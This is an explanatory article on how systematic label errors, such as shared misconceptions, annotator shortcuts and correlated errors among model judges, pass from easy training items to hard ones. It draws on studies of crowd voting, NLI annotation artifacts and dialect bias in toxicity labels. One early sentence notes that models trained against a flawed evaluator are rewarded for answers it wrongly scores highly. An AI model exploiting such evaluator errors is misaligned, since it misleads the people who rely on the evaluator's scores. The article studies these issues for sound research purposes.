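# How systematic errors in human labels on easy tasks carry over to harder ones

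## Random and systematic errors in labels

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from examples paired with answers, called *labels*. A label might be the name of the animal in a photograph, a mark on an essay, or a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" on a solution to a maths problem. A person usually supplies it. The training procedure treats every label as the target, even when it is wrong, so the kind of error matters. Some errors average out during training, but the model learns others, and these can do more damage on hard items than on the easy items where annotators made them.

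Many models trained this way are evaluators, which judge answers. They include classifiers, verifiers that check solutions, and reward models, which score a chatbot's replies after training on people's choices between pairs of replies. All are trained in much the same way. The model takes an item and outputs a number, such as the probability that a solution is correct. The training procedure computes a loss that grows with the distance between that number and the label, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. After many thousands of items, the model can judge items that nobody has labelled. Developers may then train other models to score well with the evaluator, which rewards those models for any answers it wrongly scores highly.

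People label easy items because hard ones cost more to label and attract more mistakes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that even people who hold a PhD or are studying for one can err up to 40% of the time on sufficiently specialised physics problems. People who train a model on easy items hope it will also do well on hard ones, which is called *easy-to-hard generalization*. This is plausible because a language model has already learned from a great deal of text before it is trained on a particular task, so easy examples may only need to bring out knowledge it already has.

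Evidence is mixed on whether training on easy tasks helps models with harder ones. Hase and colleagues found strong transfer on science questions, maths problems and trivia. In the planning experiments of *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy instances helped on hard ones under every method except plain fine-tuning on worked answers. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained on one level at a time, and saw gains mostly at neighbouring levels. Across wide gaps, the model sometimes did worse than it had before training. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added cues that were more conspicuous to the model than truth was, and no technique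 they tried worked reliably. In most of these experiments, though, the easy items had correct labels, whereas annotators' labels contain errors.

*Weak supervision* is training on imperfect labels. Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* attributes the need for it to the cost of labelling. According to *Safe Weakly Supervised Learning*, the supervision may be incomplete (some items have no label), inexact (the label is coarser than the task requires) or inaccurate (the label is wrong), and adding more weak supervision can sometimes make a model worse. When only easy items are labelled, the supervision is deliberately incomplete, and any labelling mistakes also make it inaccurate. The *supervisor* is the person or model that supplies the labels, and the *student* is the model trained on them. In weak-to-strong training, the supervisor is a less capable model than the student.

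### The error rate at an item

Write e(x) for the probability that the label on item x is wrong:

e(x) = P(label wrong | x)

One can think of e(x) as the share of wrong answers that a very large number of similar annotators would give for x. With *random error*, e(x) is the same for every item. For example, an annotator who accidentally misclicks on one item in twenty, regardless of its content, has an e(x) of 0.05 throughout. With *systematic error*, e(x) varies with recognisable features of the item, such as its length, topic or class. The features must be recognisable because a student can only learn a pattern that it can detect.

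For labels with two possible values, a short calculation shows why random error is fairly harmless. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets it out, following a result of Angluin and Laird from 1988. Suppose random error flips a share η of the labels, with η below one half, and a candidate model is truly wrong on a share R of items. The model disagrees with a label in two situations: the label is right and the model wrong, which happens with probability (1 − η)R, or the label is wrong and the model right, which happens with probability η(1 − R). Together these come to

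disagreement with the labels = η + R(1 − 2η)

When random error flips each label with the same probability η, below one half, a candidate's expected disagreement with the noisy labels rises with its true error rate. The candidate closest to the truth is therefore also closest to the noisy labels, so minimising disagreement still selects for it, though this takes more data. In Diochnos's bound, the number of examples that suffices grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is about 1.23 when random error flips 5% of labels and 25 when it flips 40%.

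With systematic error, the same calculation has to be done for each item. A model that is right at x disagrees with the label with probability e(x), and a model that is wrong there disagrees with probability 1 − e(x). Being wrong at x therefore raises the expected disagreement by 1 − 2e(x). This difference is positive while e(x) is below one half, and a flexible student will still find the right answer given enough data. (A student too simple to fit the truth everywhere can still learn wrong answers, because items with cleaner labels weigh more.) Above one half the difference is negative, and the student lowers its loss by being wrong. Human labels do have error rates this high on some items. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to label small photographs, and for a few classes, including streetcars, the most common label was wrong.

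*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) simulated both kinds of error. Reidsma and Carletta generated 3,000 items, each with one feature and one of five known true labels, then corrupted the labels and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They scored the network on the remaining 1,000 against both the corrupted labels and the true ones. When the corruption was random, the network scored higher against the true labels, because it had not learned the random errors. When the corruption imitated an annotator who overuses one label, the network learned to overuse that label too, and its score against the corrupted labels was too high because the test set contained the same error. If the feature was only weakly related to the true label, this could happen even when two such annotators agreed at a kappa above 0.8 (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), which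 computational linguists commonly took as proof of good data. The setup was very simple, but in general a held-out set labelled by the same people cannot expose an error they share.

### Where systematic errors come from

Systematic errors have at least three sources, and the difference between them matters a good deal if one plans to label only easy items.

A *shared misconception* is a false belief that most annotators hold. If eight in ten annotators believe that people use only a tenth of their brains, e(x) is about 0.8 on statements that repeat the claim, and a majority vote among enough annotators pushes e(x) towards 1. Such items need not be hard in the ordinary sense, and annotators answer them quickly and confidently.

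A *shortcut* is a cue that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it. For example, a hurried annotator may judge an answer correct because it is long and tidy. The annotator's errors are then concentrated on tidy wrong answers and untidy right ones. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) lists demographic factors and the way data were acquired among the common sources of such cues, and notes that they can bias the supervisor and the unlabelled data at the same time.

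*Limits of ability* cause errors only on hard items. An annotator who cannot follow a proof may fall back on a shortcut or guess. If the annotator guesses, e(x) approaches one half and the label carries no information. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes good labels on easy items and poor ones on hard items as a natural type of systematic error. In *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), the standard example is medical images, where the accuracy of a diagnosis depends on the quality and difficulty of the scan.

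The reason for labelling only easy items is that it removes most errors caused by labellers' limited ability. Errors caused by misconceptions and shortcuts remain in the data, often at a rate low enough to be mistaken for carelessness.

### A rule that is right 95% of the time

Suppose annotators label solutions to maths problems as correct or incorrect, and they only label easy school problems. They accept any solution whose final answer is about the right size, without checking the steps. This rule gives the correct label 95% of the time, because mistakes on easy problems tend to produce absurd answers. It would give the correct label only 60% of the time on hard competition problems, where wrong solutions often end in believable numbers.

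One student trained on these labels might learn the rule. Another might learn the task itself, which is to judge whether the steps are valid. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume this second student learns the task perfectly. For comparison, we also consider a set of labels made by randomly flipping 5% of the true answers, on easy and hard problems alike.

| | Right on easy problems | Right on hard problems |
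|---|---|---|
| Student that learned the rule | 95% | 60% |
| Student that learned the task | 100% | 100% |
| True answers with 5% random flips | 95% | 95% |

On easy problems the three are nearly impossible to tell apart. A careful check of 100 easy problems should find five mistakes from the rule, none from the task and five from the random flips. The same check of 100 hard problems should find about forty, none and five. If the tester grades the easy problems against the annotators' own labels, the student that learned the rule scores 100% and the student that learned the task scores 95%, which reverses their true order.

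Both sets of labels are 95% accurate, but training to minimise disagreement has a different result on each. The rule disagrees with none of the annotators' labels and the task disagrees with 5%, so training on them favours the rule. On the randomly flipped labels, the task still disagrees with 5%, but the rule, by the formula above, disagrees with 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 9.5%, so training favours the task.

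A real student may still not learn the rule, because training stops after a finite number of steps and the validity of a proof may be easier for a pretrained model to represent than the annotators' habit. Burns and colleagues see the danger in systematic errors that are easy to learn. Finding out how easily a given student learns a given error requires experiments.

### Correct, copy, amplify, extrapolate

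Training on flawed labels has four possible outcomes. On items like those in the training set, the student *corrects* the labels if it is wrong less often than they are, *copies* them if it is wrong about as often and on the same items, and *amplifies* their errors if it is wrong more often. Matching error rates alone don't show copying, because they can be a coincidence. On harder items, the student *extrapolates* if it applies the labels' mistaken rule. A student can both copy and extrapolate, as the one that learned the annotators' rule does.

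A small change to the example produces amplification, where the student makes more errors than its annotators. If the annotators use their rule on 70% of the problems and check the steps properly on the rest, 3.5% of the labels are wrong, because the rule fails on 5% of easy problems. A student that always applies the rule disagrees with 1.5% of the labels, while one that has learned the task disagrees with 3.5%. Training still favours the rule, and the student errs on 5% of problems, compared with 3.5% for the annotators. If the annotators use the rule on only 30% of problems, 1.5% of the labels are wrong. The student that applies the rule now disagrees with 3.5% of the labels and the one that has learned the task with 1.5%, so training favours the task and the student corrects the annotators' errors. The result depends on whether the annotators mislabel more or less than half of the problems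 on which the rule fails.

Extrapolation is harder to establish, because students also make mistakes on hard items for reasons unrelated to their labels. Comparing the student with an identical one trained on correct labels for the same easy items isolates the effect of the wrong labels. If the student trained on correct labels errs on 25% of hard problems and the one trained on the annotators' labels errs on 40%, the wrong labels account for a net 15 percentage points. The pattern of mistakes is also useful evidence, because a student that has extrapolated the rule, rather than only memorised the wrong labels on easy problems, will err on exactly those hard problems where a bad solution ends in a believable number.

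### Hard for whom

An item may be hard for people in general, for the supervisor who labels it, or for the student. Much of the literature has treated these three kinds of difficulty as one quantity.

For people, researchers use school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps, or how often people fail. Chess puzzles on the website Lichess, for instance, carry a rating derived from players' attempts to solve them. For a supervisor that is itself a model, Burns and colleagues offer a measure based on capability: an item is as hard as the smallest model that consistently gets it right. Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty for language models from the recorded answers of thousands of them, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model j an ability θ and each item i a difficulty β, and fits them so that

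P(model j answers item i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

where the e on the right is the mathematical constant and not the error rate. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance.

Difficulty for models is only weakly related to difficulty for people. Kordi and colleagues found weak correlations between the two on most datasets. The number of reasoning steps correlated fairly well with model difficulty on one set of maths problems (0.49) but not on another (−0.08). *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings of maths problems and the difficulty estimated from 35 models' responses. The mismatch also appears in marking. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, pooled 890 results from studies in which language models marked schoolchildren's short answers, and found that some of the questions human markers scored most easily were the hardest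 for the models. Models are also poor at predicting which items people will struggle with. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), they underestimated the difficulty of exam questions and agreed more with one another than with students' actual results.

This may explain part of the disagreement over easy-to-hard generalization. Hase and colleagues mostly sorted items by human measures, so their "hard" sets probably contained many items that were easy for the model, and transfer to those is unsurprising. For studying label errors, difficulty for the supervisor matters most, because e(x) rises when items exceed the supervisor's ability. If an item is hard for the supervisor but easy for the student, the student may be able to correct a bad label. In the reverse case, such as counting the letters in a word, annotators label items correctly, so any errors the model makes don't come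 from the labels.

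## Crowds that share a misconception

People who build datasets usually ask several annotators about each item and keep the most common answer. This works well against slips, but it fails when most annotators share a misconception. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Prelec, Seung and McCoy asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is large and historically important, but the capital is Harrisburg. Polling more people of the same kind would have made the wrong answer look more secure.

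### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose five annotators each mislabel 20% of items, independently of one another. The majority is wrong when at least three of them are wrong, which happens with probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

where the 10 and the 5 count the ways to pick which three or four annotators err. Voting has cut the error rate from 20% to 5.8%. If the five annotators err on the same 20% of items, they always vote as one, and the majority errs on 20%. The dataset's builders have paid five times for one opinion.

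Majority voting can also raise the error rate. Suppose five annotators work independently, and each has an 80% chance of error on a quarter of the items and never errs on the rest. Each annotator errs on 20% of items overall, but the majority is wrong 94% of the time on the misleading quarter, which is 23.6% of all items. This happens without any copying because the same items mislead most people.

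Prelec and colleagues asked 20 art professionals to estimate the prices of modern artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had about a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority verdict did so only about 10% of the time. Because each professional sensibly assumed that expensive works are rare, the majority vote counted the same assumption 20 times.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

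Giving better annotators more weight is an obvious improvement, but it requires knowing who they are. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate annotators' error rates without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene had patient records in mind, and their model is still commonly used. For example, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) applies it to anaesthetists' ratings of patients and dentists' ratings of teeth.

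The model gives each annotator a *confusion matrix*, a table of the probabilities of each answer given each true class. For true-or-false statements it comes down to two numbers: how often the annotator marks true statements as true, and how often false ones as false. The model also assumes *conditional independence*: once we fix an item's true class, one annotator's error tells us nothing about another's. The probability of all the answers to item i is then

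P(answers to i) = Σ_k π_k × Π_j θ_j(k, y_ij)

where π_k is the share of items in class k, y_ij is annotator j's answer, and θ_j(k, y_ij) is the probability, from j's matrix, of that answer when the true class is k.

A common way to fit the model goes like this:

1. Guess each item's true class by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and count how often each annotator gives each answer in each class. This fills in the matrices.
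3. Use the matrices to recompute the probability of each class for every item, so that annotators with lower estimated error rates count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Weighting sources by their estimated accuracy often helps. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for combining rough labelling rules, reports that doing so beat a plain majority vote by 0.1 to 7 percentage points in five applications.

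Suppose five annotators share a misconception about 20% of the items and label the rest correctly, while a sixth is always right. In step 1, the majority label is always the one the five chose. In step 2, the five get an estimated error rate of zero because they match every guessed label, while the sixth gets 20% because they disagree with 20% of the guesses. Step 3 changes nothing, so the procedure stops with the most accurate annotator ranked last.

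*Snorkel* contains a more extreme example, with ten labellers. Five always vote identically and are right half the time, and the other five err independently and are right 99% of the time. In the best-fitting model, the identical five are 100% accurate and the good five are 50% accurate. If the hidden class is whatever the identical five say, their votes have probability 1, and the other five are treated as coin tosses, with a joint probability of 1/32. If the hidden class is the truth, the identical five are treated as five separate coin tosses, which again gives 1/32, and the good labellers' votes multiply this by at most about 0.95. The false account therefore fits every item slightly better. In medicine, Torrance (1994) described a milder form of the same bias, in which methods of this family usually underestimate the error rates of dependent observers and overestimate those of any independent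 ones.

Snorkel relaxes the independence assumption. It looks for pairs of labellers whose votes are too closely related and gives their duplicated votes less weight, but this only works if some labellers don't share the error. If all of them share it, their votes contain no evidence of it, and provably no amount of unlabelled data will reveal it.

Conditional independence also fails, less obviously, when an item misleads annotators who are usually reliable. The model assumes that an annotator's answer depends on an item only through its true class, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains. It therefore gives high weight to someone who gets 45 of 50 state capitals right, even on whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, which most people like them get wrong.

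### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues also asked respondents to predict what share of other people would say yes. Their rule picks the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania tend to know that many others don't, whereas people who think it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

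In their model, an ideal respondent knows that 20 in 21 people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 2 in 3 would if it were not, but doesn't know which is the case. A yes voter is two-thirds confident that it is the capital, and so predicts a yes share of 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3, or 86%. A no voter thinks there is only a one-in-six chance that it is, and predicts 71%. The average prediction is 81%, but only 67% vote yes, so "no" is surprisingly popular. The table compares this with a model of a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

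| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidences but opposite right answers, so any method that uses only votes and confidences must get one of them wrong. The predictions distinguish the two questions.

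Prelec and colleagues tested the rule in seven studies with 490 items in total. In three of them, groups of 51, 32 and 33 respondents at MIT and Princeton judged whether the most populous city in each of the 50 US states is its capital. In a fourth, 39 online workers answered 80 true-or-false trivia questions. In a fifth, 25 dermatologists judged photographs of 80 skin lesions that had been diagnosed by biopsy. In the last two, art professionals and MIT students priced 90 artworks.

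The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on trivia. On items where respondents had also rated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. However, some of the questions were likely to mislead a majority, which left the rule plenty of room to improve on the vote. The state capital questions named the largest city, which people often mistake for the capital, and the researchers chose the trivia questions so that majorities in a pilot had been wrong on about half of them. A typical labelling task probably contains fewer such questions.

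The trivia result is the most relevant one for dataset builders, because the participants were the kind of paid online workers who label much of their data. The predicted split was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the trivia questions, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. Predictions that close to an even split rarely overturn a majority.

The rule also depends on the informed minority knowing it is a minority. Suppose 80% of people wrongly answer "yes" and expect 95% of others to agree. If the remaining 20% predict that 70% will answer "yes", the average prediction is 90%, above the actual 80%, and the rule picks the correct answer, "no". But if they also expect 95% of others to agree with them, they predict a "yes" share of 5%. The average prediction is then 77%, below the actual 80%, and the rule picks the wrong answer.

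A correct majority can lose in the same way. Suppose 90% of people are right and expect 97% agreement, while the other 10% hold a fringe belief and expect 95% to disagree with them. The right answer then gets 90% of the vote against an average prediction of 96.8%, so the fringe belief is surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues prove that their rule picks the best answer given the available evidence, but the proof assumes that respondents reason correctly from that evidence. They also accept that the evidence itself may mislead. The rule cannot pick the right answer if nobody in the crowd has it.

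### Checking agreed labels

People can agree strongly and still share a misconception. In the pilot for the trivia study, only 10% of respondents correctly accepted that Japan had the world's highest life expectancy. Detecting the majority's error required an answer from outside the group.

Most audits of large datasets have no such outside answer and rely on more annotators. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They used a classifier to flag items whose labels looked improbable, then showed flagged items and the classifier's suggested labels to five online workers each. The workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels on average. From this they estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten datasets, ranging from 0.15%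 for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10% for the drawings of QuickDraw. The figure for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was about 6%. Most of the errors were systematic, such as confusions between similar classes.

An audit like this tends to miss the errors that annotators share most widely. If annotators label nearly every coyote a dog, a classifier trained on their labels will too, and the audit won't flag the errors. The reviewers may also share the misconception. Northcutt and colleagues found a few items on which all five workers agreed on a wrong correction, though they say such cases are rare. Finding these shared errors would take evidence from outside the crowd, such as the biopsies in the dermatology study.

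### When the annotators are language models

Language models now supply many of the labels that people used to. In *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026), for example, the researchers train an evaluator on labels that mark whether individual steps of biological reasoning are correct. They get some labels by prompting a language model in three ways and others by checking how often continuations from a step reach the right final answer, then take a majority vote. They treat agreement among these sources as one sign that a label is reliable, though it is a weaker sign if the sources make the same mistakes.

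Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so one needs a measure that allows for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree on 81.3% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their CAPA is 0.46. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum.

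Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

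Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such correlation costs a panel. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers three datasets about what follows from, or best explains, a short text (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI). The reference answer for each item was the majority vote of 100 people. A fourth dataset, RewardBench, asks which of two chatbot replies is better and has fixed reference answers. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth

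k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On MNLI φ was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.2 votes, and at that correlation no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. Even on the easiest items, where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine were worth only 2.7. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation.

| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
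| Majority of nine judges | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The Dawid–Skene model recovered almost none of the loss, and on MNLI it did worse than a plain vote. Picking the best single judge requires the reference answers, so it isn't an option without them. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and wrong on 9.1% of these, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Keeping only the unanimous items would still have cut the error rate from 28% to 9.1%, but the remaining errors are those that all nine models make, which are the easiest for a student to learn. Some of these may be errors by the human crowd, since its majority set the reference, though the result on RewardBench suggests that this isn't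 the main explanation.

Kohli's judges date from 2024 and 2025, but later work in other fields points the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth 2.6 independent votes. The panel still beat each of its members, so voting among models can help. Changing the model added more than changing the prompt.

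Shared errors also affect what a student can correct. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the labels of smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. A student trained this way was right on 72% of the items that its supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right. Students gained less from this training on tasks where their errors had overlapped more with the supervisor's beforehand. The correlation was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models. Goel and colleagues didn't establish that the overlap caused the smaller gains. Testing that would require making a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable. A causal link is plausible, though, because a student that already shares its supervisor's misconception has learned nothing that would counter the wrong label.

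## Annotator habits in text datasets

For many text datasets, annotators write the items as well as label them. People who write hundreds of sentences fall into habits, and these habits can reveal the label even when the label is correct. A model can then score well by learning how the annotators write. In this case e(x) may be close to zero everywhere, so the student is learning a shortcut that happens to match the correct labels rather than learning wrong labels.

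### Sentences that give away their labels

In *natural language inference*, a model reads a sentence called the premise and judges whether, given that premise, a second sentence, the hypothesis, is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). Kohli used two datasets of such pairs, SNLI and MNLI, among others to test panels of models. To build them, researchers showed online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. The premises in SNLI are photo captions, while those in MNLI come from a wider range of texts. Most of the labels are right. Proebsting and Poliak (2025) checked 300 SNLI pairs by hand for *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* and agreed with 92.7% of the labels.

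Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that many workers used the same shortcuts to write hypotheses. For an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted words from the premise. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose or detail that the premise left open. For a contradiction, they used words like "nobody" and "never", or described someone as asleep, which contradicts almost any activity. Researchers call the resulting patterns *annotation artifacts*.

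Some of these habits may come from the annotation guidelines. The SNLI instructions included an example about two dogs running through a field. The entailment mentioned "animals outdoors", the neutral sentence said the dogs were running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction had them sitting on a couch. General words and purpose clauses like these became common throughout the dataset.

To measure how well these habits predict the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises it couldn't perform the task, yet it labeled 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI correctly. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%. No single word accounts for this accuracy, since even the words most strongly associated with a label were fairly rare.

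They then used this *premise-free baseline* to divide the test items into "easy" ones, which the classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. In hard items the usual cues are missing or misleading, but such an item may be trivial for a person. Three of the best models of the time, trained normally on both sentences, did much worse on the hard items.

| Accuracy (%) | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI, all | MNLI, easy | MNLI, hard |
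|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

A model that relied only on exactly the same cues as the classifier would score 100% on the easy items and 0% on the hard ones. The three models clearly used the premise as well. The gaps of 21 to 30 points probably overstate their reliance on cues, because hard items may also be more ambiguous or more often mislabelled. The hard items also contain cues. According to *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025), the hard part of SNLI seems to have a good deal of word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which a model could exploit.

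A more direct test is to change a cue and see whether the model's answer changes. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, added "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged. The accuracy of the best of their six models fell from 74.2% to 39.5%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Adding "and true is true" instead, which contains no negation, lowered it to 47.2%. Most of the drop therefore came from the odd ending, and the negation lowered this model's accuracy by a further 8 points. Across all six models, the further drop was between 3 and 10 points.

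Students trained on the same data can learn different cues, so a cue's presence in the data doesn't show that a given model relies on it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model edit sentences to remove a cue without changing the right answer. They tested ten cues on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that they had trained on MNLI. Removing the cue made the associated label less likely for nine of the ten cues in BERT and for six in RoBERTa. RoBERTa did not rely on the contradiction cues that BERT used.

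Gururangan and colleagues explain why deleting the easy items doesn't fix the data well. If every contradiction that contains "no" is deleted, the word remains in entailments and neutral sentences, where it becomes a new cue. Deletion also removes real knowledge, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. Each item is fine by itself, and the problem is how often certain words and labels occur together.

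### Individual habits and shared instructions

Some habits belong to individual annotators. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few people wrote most of the questions in the multiple-choice sets, and one annotator wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. BERT could recognise that annotator's questions from the text, with an F1 score of 0.8 (1 is perfect). Adding each question's annotator to the input raised BERT's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4%.

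Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on OpenBookQA questions by people who had written none of its training data. Its accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. To check whether these people had just written harder questions, the researchers took the most productive annotators and moved 10% to 30% of each one's questions from the test set into the training set. This should have made little difference if the questions were hard in themselves, but accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both multiple-choice sets.

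On MNLI the same change made almost no difference. That dataset has about 400,000 items written by 380 people, and BERT did poorly at distinguishing even those who wrote the most. Yet MNLI has many artifacts, so the habits behind them must be common among annotators.

Instructions are probably a common source of these habits. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined the example questions shown to annotators for 14 datasets. On average, 73% of a dataset's examples followed the same pattern of a few words, and so did about 61% of the items that annotators then wrote. In one set of questions about how long events last, every example began with "how long", as did 88% of the collected questions.

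The task itself might call for such wording, so Parmar and colleagues ran a survey in which ten graduate students wrote questions from the instructions. The "how long" pattern made up 68% of the questions when the instructions included examples and 38% when they didn't. For a second dataset, the main pattern made up 32% with examples and 8% without. The survey is tiny, but the large effect suggests that the datasets' builders created part of the habit through their examples.

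Parmar and colleagues also trained models only on items that followed the pattern. They tested two sizes of the language model T5 on six datasets. On average, the smaller model scored 8.6 points lower on items without the pattern, and the larger one 4.4 points lower. Training on all the items reduced these gaps to 5.2 and 1.4 points. Larger models seem to depend less on the wording of the training items, though size made less difference with BART, another language model.

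### Toxicity labels and dialect

Datasets of toxic language usually consist of existing online posts, so annotators supply only the labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, which online workers had labelled with categories such as "offensive", "abusive" and "hateful". Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect from its words. The more a tweet resembled African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, the more likely workers were to label it offensive in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and abusive in the larger one (0.35).

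This correlation doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because the tweets may also differ in content. For stronger evidence, Sap and colleagues gave different instructions to three separate groups of workers, who rated the same 1,351 tweets. Each group gave every tweet five ratings. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the ratings of tweets in African American English.

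| Workers answering "yes" (%) | Tweet only | With dialect | With race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could offend someone | 42.5 | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| Offends me | 26.9 | 23.2 | 18.0 |

All of these drops were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on "offends me". The new instructions also mentioned that some words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so workers may partly have been following a hint. Still, workers rated the same tweets differently depending on what they knew about the speaker. Without that information, many seem to have mistaken ordinary features of the dialect for rudeness. About three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white.

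Annotators' labels also vary with their attitudes. According to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic.

Sap and colleagues trained a neural network on each collection to see how the skew would affect its predictions. Among tweets that the annotators had not labelled offensive, the network trained on the smaller collection classified 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Among tweets not labelled abusive in the larger collection, the network trained on that collection classified 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively.

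In the smaller collection, the network amplified the skew. It mislabeled 5.7% of the African American English tweets. It wrongly labeled at most 1.9% of them "none" or "hate speech", so it wrongly labeled at least 3.8% "offensive". It therefore labeled at least 1.9 percentage points more of these tweets offensive than the annotators had. The increase is small partly because the annotators had already labeled roughly nine in ten of them offensive. When nearly all examples of a dialect have the same label, that label is usually the best guess for a tweet the model can't classify confidently.

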